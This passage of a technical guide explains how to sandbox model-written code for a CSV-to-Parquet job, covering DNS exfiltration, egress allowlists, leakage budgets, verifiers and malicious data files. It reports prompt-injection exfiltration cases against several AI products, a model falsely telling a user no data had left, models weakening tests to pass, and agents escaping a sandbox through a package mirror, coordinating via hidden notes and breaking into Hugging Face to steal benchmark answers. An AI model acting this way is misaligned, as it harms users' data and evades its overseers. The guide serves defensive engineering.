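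gVisor or a microVM is the better choice for code written by a model. Either adds about a second or less to a 40-second job and means an attacker has to get past more than the host's kernel. If the operator has installed gVisor, adding `--runtime runsc` to the Docker options runs the job under it.

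## How can data leave a sandbox whose network is supposed to be closed?

The orders container has no network, but many other jobs need some connection, perhaps to cloud storage or a package server. Several hosted sandboxes had openings that their users didn't know about. Attackers can use such openings for exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who isn't entitled to it. Code that is allowed to read the customers' addresses only needs a way to send them, so attackers don't have to break out of the container or microVM.

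Egress is any traffic that leaves the sandbox, including name lookups and package requests. Data can also leave without network traffic, in the text and files that the executor collects.

| Exit | How data could leave | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The code sends the file to an outside server | No network, or a firewall outside the sandbox that refuses everything not on an allowlist |
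| Name lookup | The code looks up a name that contains the data | No lookups, or lookups only for approved names |
| Permitted service that accepts uploads | The code uploads the file to an attacker's account there | Restrict the account and the operation as well as the server |
| Cloud storage role | The code uses the sandbox's cloud permissions to read more files or copy data elsewhere | No role, with a broker to move the files |
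| Text returned to the model | The code prints data, and the agent passes it on through another tool | A short reply in a fixed form |
| Output file | The code hides data in a file that goes to an outsider | Fix the recipient in advance and check the file |

A package mirror, which supplies copies of software libraries, can also become an exit if it passes requests on to other servers.

### How a name lookup carries data

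Before a program can connect to files.example, it must look up the server's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS). The program sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and read the names that people look up under it.

If code in the sandbox looks up a domain name that contains a customer's postcode, the postcode reaches the domain's owner even if a firewall then blocks the connection. The owner can also send instructions back in the DNS answers.

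Sending data through DNS lookups is slow, because each name can have at most 253 characters. If the 12 million email addresses in orders.csv average 20 characters, sending them all would take nearly a million lookups. To finish within the job's 120 seconds, the code would have to make about 8,000 lookups per second, which even simple monitoring should catch. But the addresses of a hundred customers would fit in about ten lookups, and a password would fit in one.

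### The Amazon Bedrock AgentCore case

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, whose Code Interpreter runs generated code in Firecracker microVMs. AWS advertised the tool's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. When its researchers tried to connect to a test server, the connection failed, but the lookup reached them.

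AWS asked for proof that an attacker could control the sandbox this way. BeyondTrust built a demonstration that started with a CSV file containing instructions. If the agent's software puts the file's contents in the prompt, those instructions can influence the Python that the model writes (prompt injection). In the demonstration, the code received commands in DNS answers and sent back the results in further lookups. The researchers used this channel to list the cloud storage that the Code Interpreter could read, then retrieved customer records, access keys and revenue figures, all invented for the test.

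The CSV is the least certain part of the attack, since BeyondTrust doesn't report how often models follow instructions in such a file. A planner that never sees the rows can't follow instructions in them. But an attacker could also get code into the sandbox through one of the more than 270 third-party packages that the Code Interpreter includes.

AWS took more than seven months to close the channel:

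| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that lookups leave the sandbox |
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces the finding |
| 20 October 2025 | BeyondTrust submits the full demonstration |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS says it has rolled back the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a better one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS says it won't fix the behaviour and will change its documentation |
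| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode has to reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and programs use DNS to find S3. In the new documentation, AWS promised "limited external network access" instead of none.

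The sandbox did need S3, but that didn't require lookups of every name on the internet, because a resolver can answer for Amazon's names and refuse the rest. Customers also relied on the original wording when they decided what the sandbox could access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says users often give these sandboxes powerful permissions they would never give to code with internet access.

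Unit 42 found the same opening independently and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback. Its researchers had noticed that the microVM held a prepared web address for uploading logs to S3, which suggested that some DNS lookups had to work. They tested an unrelated public name, and it resolved too.

### AWS's three network modes

AWS's *Resource management* describes three modes for the Code Interpreter. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three on 26 April 2026, shortly after the fix.

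| Mode | Intended access | Result of Gebala's test |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The internet | Lookups and connections to outside servers worked |
| Sandbox | Limited access to AWS services, including S3 | Lookups worked only for AWS names, and connections only to S3 |
| VPC (virtual private cloud) | The customer's own private network | Connections to outside servers failed, but outside lookups worked until Gebala added a DNS firewall |

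AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation. Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but AWS's default DNS resolver still looked up outside domain names. After Gebala added a firewall rule that allowed only Amazon's domain names, the same lookup failed. Gebala tested only lookups and didn't try to send data through them.

AWS told Unit 42 that customers could add a DNS firewall in VPC mode. A customer who switched to VPC mode but missed that advice would still have the original weakness, even though AWS had removed it from Sandbox mode. An automated check might not reveal the problem. AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* checks only the mode, so it marks Public and Sandbox as non-compliant and passes VPC with or without a DNS firewall.

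### Permissions attached to the sandbox

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a program can use without a stored password. Code in the sandbox can do whatever its role allows, so the role determines what the code can steal. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account. It also had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and to all the passwords and keys in Secrets Manager, although a conversion job needs none of these permissions.

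Other parts of AgentCore accept the same roles, so a developer can easily give the Code Interpreter a role meant for a component that needs more access. In a second article, Unit 42 reported that the roles the toolkit creates automatically let one agent read other agents' memories, download any container image in the account and run code in any other Code Interpreter.

AWS replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* advises developers to name the specific resources a production agent may use. That is good advice, but some developers will still use the unsafe default roles in production.

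Even with DNS closed, data could still leave through S3. Gebala points out that code in Sandbox mode can obtain the role's credentials and connect to S3. If the role allows writing to an attacker's bucket, the code could copy data there. Gebala didn't test this route, but narrow permissions on the role would block it. In the orders job, the broker delivers and collects the files, so the sandbox needs no role.

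### Name lookups in ChatGPT and Claude

The sandbox in which ChatGPT runs Python had a similar opening. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox blocked direct connections but still allowed DNS lookups. An attacker could start the leak with a single malicious prompt, perhaps advertised as a productivity trick for users to paste into a chat, or hide the instructions in a custom version of ChatGPT.

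The researchers built a custom "personal doctor" to demonstrate the attack. A user uploaded lab results and described some symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked ChatGPT whether the data had gone anywhere, the reply was that it hadn't.

OpenAI had assumed that blocking direct connections closed the network, and the safeguards in the chat depended on that assumption. ChatGPT normally shows an approval prompt before it sends data to an outside service, but the model didn't classify a lookup as sending data, so no prompt appeared. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published.

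Claude's sandbox sent web traffic through a proxy that refused unapproved destinations. According to Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox*, the DNS lookup happened before the proxy decided whether to allow a connection, so data could leave through the lookup even when the proxy correctly refused it. Anthropic had assumed in its design that nothing could leave before that check. Zenity Labs demonstrated the leak with a Google Drive document whose hidden instructions told Claude to "test" its network restrictions.

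Zenity Labs reported the problem on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed the channel. By 29 May 2026, a newer deployment had reintroduced the flaw and reopened the channel. Another researcher had already reported this to Anthropic, so Anthropic closed Zenity Labs' second report as a duplicate.

For the second demonstration, the researchers used a file in pickle, a Python format for saved objects. Opening a pickle file can run code stored inside it. Claude opened the file to see what it contained, and didn't have to follow any written instruction for the code to run. CSV has no such feature, so a conversion tool that accepts only CSV avoids this risk.

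AWS and Anthropic both deployed fixes that later stopped applying. A small test before each release could catch this. Code inside the sandbox looks up a new name under a domain the operator owns. If the lookup reaches that domain's server, the operator blocks the release. The shop could run the same test in its orders container, and no lookup should reach the server.

### Allowlists and the servers on them

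When a job does need the network, an egress allowlist can limit it to particular servers. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how the hosting company Vercel does this in its Sandbox product. The firewall runs on the host, where code inside the microVM can't change it. For each encrypted connection, it does the following:

1. It intercepts the connection before any data leaves the host.
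2. It reads the server's name, which is normally visible at the start of an encrypted connection.
3. It compares the name and the numeric address with the customer's rules.
4. It opens the connection or refuses it.

The firewall applies the same list of names to DNS lookups. Customers can also change the rules during a job, for example by allowing a package server during set-up and removing all access before generated code runs.

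A sandbox should check both DNS lookups and connections. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, warns that a DNS firewall doesn't stop code from connecting directly to a numeric address. The ChatGPT sandbox had the opposite gap, blocking direct connections but allowing DNS lookups. Tuttle notes that allowlists can fail in other ways too. For example, an empty list may allow everything, or a firewall and a proxy may interpret the same name differently.

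Even a correctly enforced allowlist controls only which server receives the data. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack on a Claude sandbox that could reach Anthropic's servers. Hidden instructions made Claude run code that used the attacker's access key to upload a file, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to SecurityWeek, the service accepted up to 30 MB at a time, far more than DNS can practically carry.

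The designers had assumed that a trusted company's server was a safe destination, although anyone could open an account there. Anthropic first dismissed the report and later accepted it as a valid vulnerability, according to OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the company Prompt Armor then found the same route out of another Anthropic product in January 2026.

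Vercel's firewall offers a possible remedy. It can keep the customer's access key outside the sandbox and add it to each permitted request, replacing any key the code supplied, so an attacker's upload would go to the customer's own account. The customer can also limit which operations are permitted, for example by allowing prompts to a model but blocking file uploads. To do this, the firewall has to decrypt the traffic to that server, which makes the firewall more complex and more sensitive.

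Data can also leave through a permitted server that contacts other servers. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw of this kind that the security start-up AIR found in Vercel Sandbox. Computers use digital certificates to prove their identity, and a server that receives one may contact another server to check it. AIR made a certificate that caused a permitted server to contact an attacker's server and pass on data, without the sandbox ever connecting to the attacker.

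Vercel's firewall checked only the sandbox's own connections, which wasn't enough. AIR said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used it, but couldn't rule that out.

For two weeks in August, Vercel offered up to $50,000 per report in a programme that counted getting data past the firewall as a break of the sandbox (Vercel, 2026). AIR published about six weeks after the programme ended. The demonstrated attack needs an approved server, so it shouldn't work under Vercel's strictest policy, which blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS. The orders job can use that policy, but a job that installs packages can't.

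The rules also need protection. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports a flaw, which Docker has fixed, in Docker's sandbox product. After a developer approved an add-on, a malicious update to it could redirect the developer's access keys to an attacker's server. This resembles a script changing after approval, so the policy gate should hash the network rules and the list of allowed destinations for each key, along with convert.py.

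### A leakage budget for the reply

Even with the network closed, the executor returns a result to the model. If the agent has other tools, such as email, it could pass that result on. The shop can limit the risk with a leakage budget, a cap on how much information the code can send through one channel.

Suppose the reply consists of one of four status codes and a row count from 0 to 12 million. The code can choose among 4 × 12,000,001 different replies, so the formula used earlier for the column summary gives this limit:

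log₂(4 × 12,000,001) ≈ 25.5 bits

The budget is therefore about 26 bits per run. Free text carries much more, because each byte holds 8 bits.

| What leaves the sandbox | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One of four status codes | 2 bits |
| Status code, and whether the row count is correct | 3 bits |
| Status code and row count | 26 bits |
| 500 bytes of printed text | 4,000 bits |
| 10,000 bytes of printed text | 80,000 bits |
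| One 30 MB upload | 240 million bits |
| A 2.5 GB Parquet file | 20 billion bits |

The manifest allows 500 characters, enough for about 25 email addresses and far more than 26 bits. To enforce the 26-bit budget, the executor has to build the reply itself. It accepts only a known status code and a whole number in the permitted range, and replaces anything else with an error code. If it also counts the rows in the original file, it can report whether the counts match instead of passing on the number, which reduces the budget to 3 bits.

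The 26-bit limit holds whatever the code does, even if the planner, the reviewer and every scanner missed an attack, so nobody has to recognize stolen data in the output. Twenty-six bits are too few to spell out a typical email address or to carry an instruction from a customer's note back to the model.

But a small leak can do harm. Identifying one order among 12 million takes only 24 bits. An attacker who has a list of names needs just one bit to learn whether a particular person is a customer. In Check Point's medical example, the valuable part of the document was a short conclusion, so the attacker didn't need the rest.

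Code can also leak data in pieces over repeated runs. A 16-digit referrer identifier contains about 53 bits, so it doesn't fit in one reply, but the code could send it in three. A retry loop makes this easy because each failed attempt returns another reply. The shop should set the bit budget for the whole job and limit the number of attempts. If thousands of jobs read the same file, the total across jobs matters too.

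The calculation also leaves out any channel that nobody thought to count. If the executor reports the running time in milliseconds, the code can choose among about 120,000 values by waiting before it exits, which adds 17 bits. Reporting whole seconds reduces this to 7 bits, and omitting the time removes this channel from the reply. Reporting an exact file size could add as many as 31 bits. None of these limits would have helped AWS's customers while DNS was open.

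Limiting the reply to 26 bits doesn't ensure that it's true, either. The code could write only five million rows and report 12 million, a number that fits within the limit.

The Parquet file has to carry the shop's data, so the amount it may carry can't be tightly limited. The risk depends on who receives it. If it goes only to analysts who may already see every column, they learn nothing new from a hidden copy of the email addresses. The risk is greater if the shop sends a delivery company a version with only the order numbers and postcodes, because the code could hide email addresses in the file's metadata. Trusted software therefore has to check the file before it leaves.

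## How should the Parquet file and the printed output be checked?

When convert.py finishes, the executor has a file, orders.parquet, and some printed text. The file may contain wrong values, such as damaged postcodes, and it may also be dangerous to open, for example because its metadata carries an attack. Each problem needs its own check because either can occur without the other.

### What default types do to the orders

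Pandas and PyArrow both guess a column's type from its values, but they don't always make the same guess.

| Value in the CSV file | pandas default | PyArrow default | Type the shop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 02139 | 2139 | 2139 | Text |
| Referrer 9007199254740993, with blanks elsewhere | 9007199254740992 | Unchanged | 64-bit integer |
| Amount 49.90 | Nearest binary fraction | Nearest binary fraction | Decimal with two places |
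| The note "N/A" | Missing | Unchanged | Text |
| Blank note | Missing | Empty text | Text, marked as missing |

The referrer in the table is 2^53 + 1, and pandas starts to round identifiers above 2^53 when their column has blanks. The slightly larger identifiers ending in 995, 996 and 997 all become the one ending in 996, so a referral report would credit all three referrers' orders to one of them.

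To avoid this, the script can use `Int64`, a separate type described in pandas' *Nullable integer data type*. This type holds blanks without rounding the identifiers. The script can read postcodes as `str`. The text type introduced in pandas 3.0 doesn't help by itself, because by default pandas uses it only for columns it has already judged to be text.

PyArrow records blanks separately, so the identifiers survive. It still strips leading zeros from postcodes, even when they are quoted in the CSV file, because Apache Arrow also infers the types of quoted values. If every referrer_id in the first block is blank, the batch reader treats the column as containing only blanks, and the first real identifier stops the job with an error. The shop then doesn't get its file, though this is better than silently damaging the data.

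The revised script sets every type, which fills in the `TYPES` that the batch version left out:

```python
TYPES = pa.schema([
    ("order_id", pa.int64()),
    ("customer_email", pa.string()),
    ("postcode", pa.string()),
    ("referrer_id", pa.int64()),
    ("amount", pa.decimal128(10, 2)),
    ("note", pa.string()),
])

convert_options = csv.ConvertOptions(
    column_types=TYPES,
    null_values=[""],            # only a blank counts as missing
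    strings_can_be_null=True,    # including in text columns
)
```

According to Apache Arrow's *pyarrow.csv.ConvertOptions*, `column_types` turns off type guessing for the columns it lists. The other two settings make PyArrow treat a blank note as missing and keep a note that reads "N/A". They also make the job fail if an amount reads "n/a", which PyArrow might accept as a missing value by default.

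The shop has to compare the output with the original, because the library may not apply the types it was given. One pandas user reported that when pandas used PyArrow to read the file, postcode-like values lost their zeros even with the type set to `str`.

### A verification routine

The routine below reads orders.csv with Python's built-in `csv` module and orders.parquet with PyArrow. It turns every Parquet value back into text and compares the two files. `SCHEMA` has the same contents as `TYPES` but comes from the approved manifest, not from convert.py.

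```python
import csv
import hashlib
import pyarrow as pa
import pyarrow.parquet as pq

def csv_rows(path):
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        reader = csv.reader(f, strict=True)
        if next(reader) != SCHEMA.names:
            raise ValueError("unexpected column names")
        for row in reader:
            if row:                              # skip empty lines
                yield [value or None for value in row]

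def parquet_rows(path):
    with pq.ParquetFile(path) as f:
        for batch in f.iter_batches(batch_size=50_000):
            batch.validate(full=True)
            yield from zip(*(column.cast(pa.string()).to_pylist()
                             for column in batch.columns))

def summarize(rows):
    count = 0
    nulls = [0] * len(SCHEMA)
    sums = [hashlib.sha256() for _ in SCHEMA]
    for row in rows:
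        if len(row) != len(SCHEMA):
            raise ValueError("wrong number of fields")
        count += 1
        for i, value in enumerate(row):
            if value is None:
                nulls[i] += 1
                sums[i].update(b"-")
            else:
                data = value.encode()
                sums[i].update(b"%d:" % len(data) + data)
    return count, nulls, [s.digest() for s in sums]

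def verify(csv_path, parquet_path):
    if not pq.read_schema(parquet_path).equals(SCHEMA):
        return "wrong_schema"
    expected = summarize(csv_rows(csv_path))
    actual = summarize(parquet_rows(parquet_path))
    names = ("row_count", "null_count", "checksum")
    for name, a, b in zip(names, expected, actual):
        if a != b:
            return "wrong_" + name
    return "verified"
```

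A column's checksum is a SHA-256 hash of all its values in order. The code prefixes each value with its length, so that "12" followed by "3" gives a different hash from "1" followed by "23". The checksums alone would catch any change to a value, but the other comparisons help identify what went wrong.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Postcodes stored as numbers | `wrong_schema` |
| Script stopped after five million rows | `wrong_row_count` |
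| Notes reading "N/A" turned into blanks | `wrong_null_count` |
| Identifiers rounded, then converted back to integers | `wrong_checksum` |
| Two customers' addresses swapped | `wrong_checksum` |

The fourth fault is the most likely to get past a casual check. A model that receives `wrong_schema` may convert the damaged column back to integers, which corrects the type but leaves the values wrong.

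The routine assumes every amount in the CSV file has two decimal places, because it treats 49.9 and 49.90 as different. It also reports a problem if the conversion sorts the rows. In plain Python, checking 12 million rows will probably take a few minutes, so the verifier needs a longer time limit than the conversion. If this is too slow, a shop could compare the counts for the whole file and the values for only a random sample, but a sample can easily miss a fault in only a few rows.

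### Who should write the verifier?

The planner that wrote convert.py shouldn't also write its test. If the planner treats postcodes as numbers, its test will probably do the same, read 2139 from both files and pass. If a customer's note has influenced the planner, the test could just return "verified". In a retry loop, a model that keeps failing the test can weaken it instead of fixing the conversion.

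An engineer should write the verifier once and keep it in the fixed image. It runs after the first sandbox has stopped, so convert.py can't change it. Checking with a second model instead is less reliable, because that model may make the same wrong assumption about postcodes as the first.

Using a different CSV parser also helps, because PyArrow could misread the CSV the same way twice. The routine still relies on PyArrow to read the Parquet file, so a compromised copy could write wrong values and then return the expected ones when reading the file back. A team concerned about this can use another Parquet library in the verifier.

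Checking the form of the output is much easier than checking its content. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla et al., 2026) describes a system in which several agents write Python to answer questions about a table. Software rejects any result that isn't a single named table with at least one row, and a model then judges the rest. On a benchmark of 246 questions, the system raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 71%. Failures of form nearly disappeared, so most of the remaining 29% had the right form but were wrong. The system had no answer key to consult while running, but the orders job has one, because the CSV file already contains every correct value.

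### Data files that attack their readers

If a program trusts a Parquet file's metadata too much, someone who controls the file can make the program run code.

PyArrow had such a flaw, which Pitrou (2023) rated critical in *CVE-2023-47248*. In versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0, a malicious Parquet file could run any code on the machine that read it. The weakness was in extension types, which let programmers define their own column types. A file stores the definition in its metadata, and the reader rebuilds the type from it. One kind of extension type stored its definition as a pickle, which can run code when a program opens it. Apache Arrow (2023) fixed the flaw in version 14.0.1 and, for people who couldn't upgrade, supplied a separate package that disables the vulnerable feature. According to Apache Arrow's *pyarrow.PyExtensionType*, PyArrow no longer loads this kind of type by default.

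Parquet's Java library had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-30065, in a module that reads schemas written for Avro, another data format. Wu (2025), in *CVE-2025-30065*, reported that a malicious schema in a file's metadata could run any code in versions up to 1.15.0, and recommended version 1.15.1. That version restricted which Java packages a schema could call on, but its default list of trusted packages still let an attacker run malicious code. The remaining flaw affected only two of the module's three ways of reading data, and Apache fixed it in version 1.15.2.

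Another package can reintroduce a fixed flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41486* (2026) describes how Ray, a system for running Python on many machines, added its own extension types to PyArrow. From version 2.49.0 until the fix in 2.55.0, Ray passed the metadata for these types to a pickle reader, so a malicious file could run code before PyArrow read any rows. Ray's developers had fixed a related flaw in 2024 but reintroduced the problem in 2025 when they replaced the old code. Even with PyArrow fully updated, a program reading the file would have been exposed if it also used Ray's data tools.

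A Parquet file can be used to attack the program that reads it without running any code. To open an encrypted file, the reader requests the key from a key service. Apache warned in September 2026 that in versions 1.12 to 1.18.0 of one Java package, the file could supply that service's address. Unless the application set or checked the address, the reader could send its access token to an attacker. The orders job uses no encryption, but because such flaws exist, a program with credentials shouldn't be the first to open an unknown file.

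### A second sandbox for the verifier

The broker should copy orders.parquet without opening it as a table. The verifier then runs in a new container that holds the two data files, the fixed software and nothing else of value. The container has no network access or credentials, and both files are read-only.

Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* for its C++ library, on which PyArrow is built, says that a program must not assume the reader returns valid data from an untrusted Parquet file, even when it reports no error. The verifier therefore calls `validate(full=True)`. A text column stores the position of each value, and according to Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* for its data format, an invalid position can make the program crash or read unrelated memory, which may hold confidential data.

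The second rule is to limit memory, because a small compressed file can expand enormously. Arrow can limit the memory it uses for data, but that limit doesn't cover smaller structures such as column names. The container's memory limit covers everything.

A second sandbox protects the server, but it can't guarantee that the verifier's result is correct. A malicious file that takes over PyArrow while the verifier is reading it may make the verifier report "verified", and the file will then go on to the analysts. Keeping the verifier's few packages up to date makes this less likely. The analysts' programs need updates too, since a file that is harmless to PyArrow may still exploit a bug in a Java reader.

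The checksums also don't cover the metadata, where code could hide customers' addresses. To remove anything hidden there, the verifier can write the checked rows to a new file with only the approved schema and discard the original. This also removes any malicious schema meant for another reader. But it practically repeats the conversion, so the shop might as well have used the fixed conversion tool. The extra work makes more sense when generated code does something that a fixed tool can't.

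### Files that trusted programs act on later

Other kinds of output can be dangerous without exploiting a bug in a file reader. The security company Pillar spent several months looking for ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents. In July, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported seven escapes in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself. Miner (2026) collected the vendors' responses in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*.

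| Product | What the agent wrote or used | What happened outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A settings file | Cursor ran a command from it when the agent finished its turn | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Git folder under an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension triggered a command in it | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension ran it | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
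| Codex CLI | A Git command that needed no approval | It changed a setting, and the next Git command ran another program | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | A list of editor tasks | The editor ran a task when the user reopened the project | Google downgraded the report |
| Antigravity | A macOS feature that the sandbox's rules hadn't forbidden | It started a program outside | Google downgraded the report |
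| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's control socket | Docker gave access to the user's files | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called it informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |

Google judged both Antigravity attacks difficult to exploit, because an attacker must first trick the user or get the user to trust a project that contains hidden instructions. According to Miner, Pillar's posts list no fix for either. Google is right about that requirement, but people who use coding agents often open other people's projects. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are better evidence than Pillar's own account that most of the findings were real.

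Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any project settings that can start a program as sensitive, and asking for approval when an agent creates or changes them. They would also run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. A coding agent needs these rules because it edits projects, which contain settings. A conversion job can follow the simpler rule that only one data file comes out.

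The executor applies this rule after the first container has stopped:

```python
import os
import shutil
import stat

fd = os.open("/jobs/42/out/orders.parquet",
             os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK)
with os.fdopen(fd, "rb") as source:
    info = os.fstat(fd)
    if (not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode)     # an ordinary file
            or info.st_nlink != 1          # with no second name
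            or info.st_size > 2_500_000_000):
        raise ValueError("output refused")
    with open("/jobs/42/checked/orders.parquet", "xb") as copy:
        shutil.copyfileobj(source, copy)
```

The executor collects only the file with the fixed name, so it never picks up a settings file or a script that the code left beside the output. `O_NOFOLLOW` makes opening the file fail if it is a symbolic link. Without it, convert.py could replace orders.parquet with a link to a password file on the host, and the executor would copy the passwords into the shop's results. `O_NONBLOCK` stops the executor from hanging if the code has left a named pipe, a special file that makes a reader wait for data. The size check is needed even though the output disk holds only 2.5 GB, because a file with empty stretches can be much larger than the disk space it uses, and copying it could fill the host's disk.

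The verifier has to read the file successfully as Parquet before the executor delivers it, because any file can be given a Parquet name. The delivered copy should go to a data folder outside any software project, so that no editor or Git extension scans it for settings.

### Printed output and error messages

A customer's note can reach the model through an error message, even if convert.py prints no rows. PyArrow's error message includes any value it can't convert, and it can include the whole row when the number of fields is wrong. The record PyArrow creates for an invalid row also has a field for the row's text, according to Apache's source code. If the shop's export doesn't put notes in quotation marks, any customer can cause a wrong number of fields by typing a comma. The rest of the note can contain an instruction, and 500 characters are plenty for one.

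Some systems send data back to the model on purpose. In Picariello and colleagues' system, an agent looks at the first 20 rows and writes a description of the table, with sample values, and every later prompt includes that description. The models that judge the results also see a preview of each one. The previews probably help them spot wrong answers, but an instruction in one of the rows shown could reach several agents. In the orders job, even a final message with the first five rows of the new file would show the model customers' notes.

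Structured results avoid this. The script runs inside the sandbox, where it can read PyArrow's error message without putting the text in front of a model. It translates the message into a return code, and the executor looks the code up in a fixed table:

```python
REPLIES = {
    0: {"status": "converted"},
    137: {"status": "stopped_at_limit"},
}
for i, name in enumerate(SCHEMA.names):
    REPLIES[10 + i] = {"status": "value_does_not_fit", "column": name}

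reply = REPLIES.get(return_code, {"status": "failed"})
```

Code 137 means the system killed the process, usually because it had reached the memory or time limit. If the reply is "converted", the executor runs the verifier and sends the verifier's result to the model instead. The verifier can report success, four kinds of mismatch or a failure of its own, so the model can receive 14 different replies. Each run therefore uses less than 4 bits of the leakage budget. The column names are safe to include because the shop's own system wrote them.

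Fischer and colleagues use a looser version in their research assistant. Its search tools label each result with an outcome such as "not_found" and return a compact result instead of a whole document. This gives the model more information than a stricter version would, but any text in the result can still contain an instruction.

With only a fixed reply, the planner has less information for repairing its code. The reply shows that a value in the amount column doesn't fit, but not that somebody typed "n/a". Trusted code can often supply enough detail by counting the amounts that aren't numbers, which shows whether the problem is one bad row or a different number format. If that isn't enough, an analyst can read the full error in a log that the executor keeps outside the message list. The log needs the same care as the orders file because it may contain customers' details, and giving it to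 another agent to summarize would expose a model to the notes again.

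## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's dataset workers show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the servers that process Hugging Face users' datasets. Like the orders container, those servers open other people's files and convert them to Parquet. The incident therefore involved two sandboxes, one for code written by agents and one for files uploaded by strangers.

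The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions and tried to steal them instead of solving the tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length.

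### The package mirror in OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's containers gave each agent a shell, Python and a way to install packages, but the ExploitGym containers had no direct internet connection. Packages came from an internal mirror that ran JFrog's Artifactory. The mirror fetched any package it didn't already have, so it needed its own outside connection. Many of the containers also used the same credential for the mirror, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

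The trouble began two months earlier, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files. This technique, called server-side request forgery, gets a server to send a request to an address that the program can't reach itself. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the mirror.

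Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, which created a message board. The shared credential let agents write to the mirror as well as read from it, so the board didn't depend on any software flaw. In Lampson's terms, the mirror was a storage channel between programs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents were using the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

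On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how the mirror renewed credentials and gave themselves administrator access to it. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Internal responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

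Responders discovered that agents had administrator access only after the agents' heavy use made the mirror unavailable on 4 July. They rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the functions they knew to be vulnerable. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got onto the internet again through another flaw in the same product. They also started a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders, which the mirror still let them create.

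On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its outgoing connections, so it went through the mirror instead. Stronger container isolation would not have blocked that route. Isolation mattered more on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from one of the mirror's own containers to the machine running it. Containers carry this risk because they share a kernel with their host, though this second break-in played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

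Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the design a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. The criticism is fair, and the remedy has long been known. But the agents also found at least three previously unknown flaws in a commercial product within a few weeks, so operators who rely on such flaws being hard to find now have less time to fix a weak design.

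### Hugging Face's conversion workers

Hugging Face shows each dataset on its site as a table. Its *Dataset viewer* describes automatic conversion of all datasets to Parquet as the main feature of the software behind these tables. Its *Server infrastructure* describes workers that take jobs from a queue. One job lists the parts of a dataset, another extracts the first 100 rows, and a third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet and publishes the result. OpenAI's report says that the first leak came through the 100-row preview. The Parquet job comes from the same queue and must open the same uploaded files, so it needs the same protection as the preview job.

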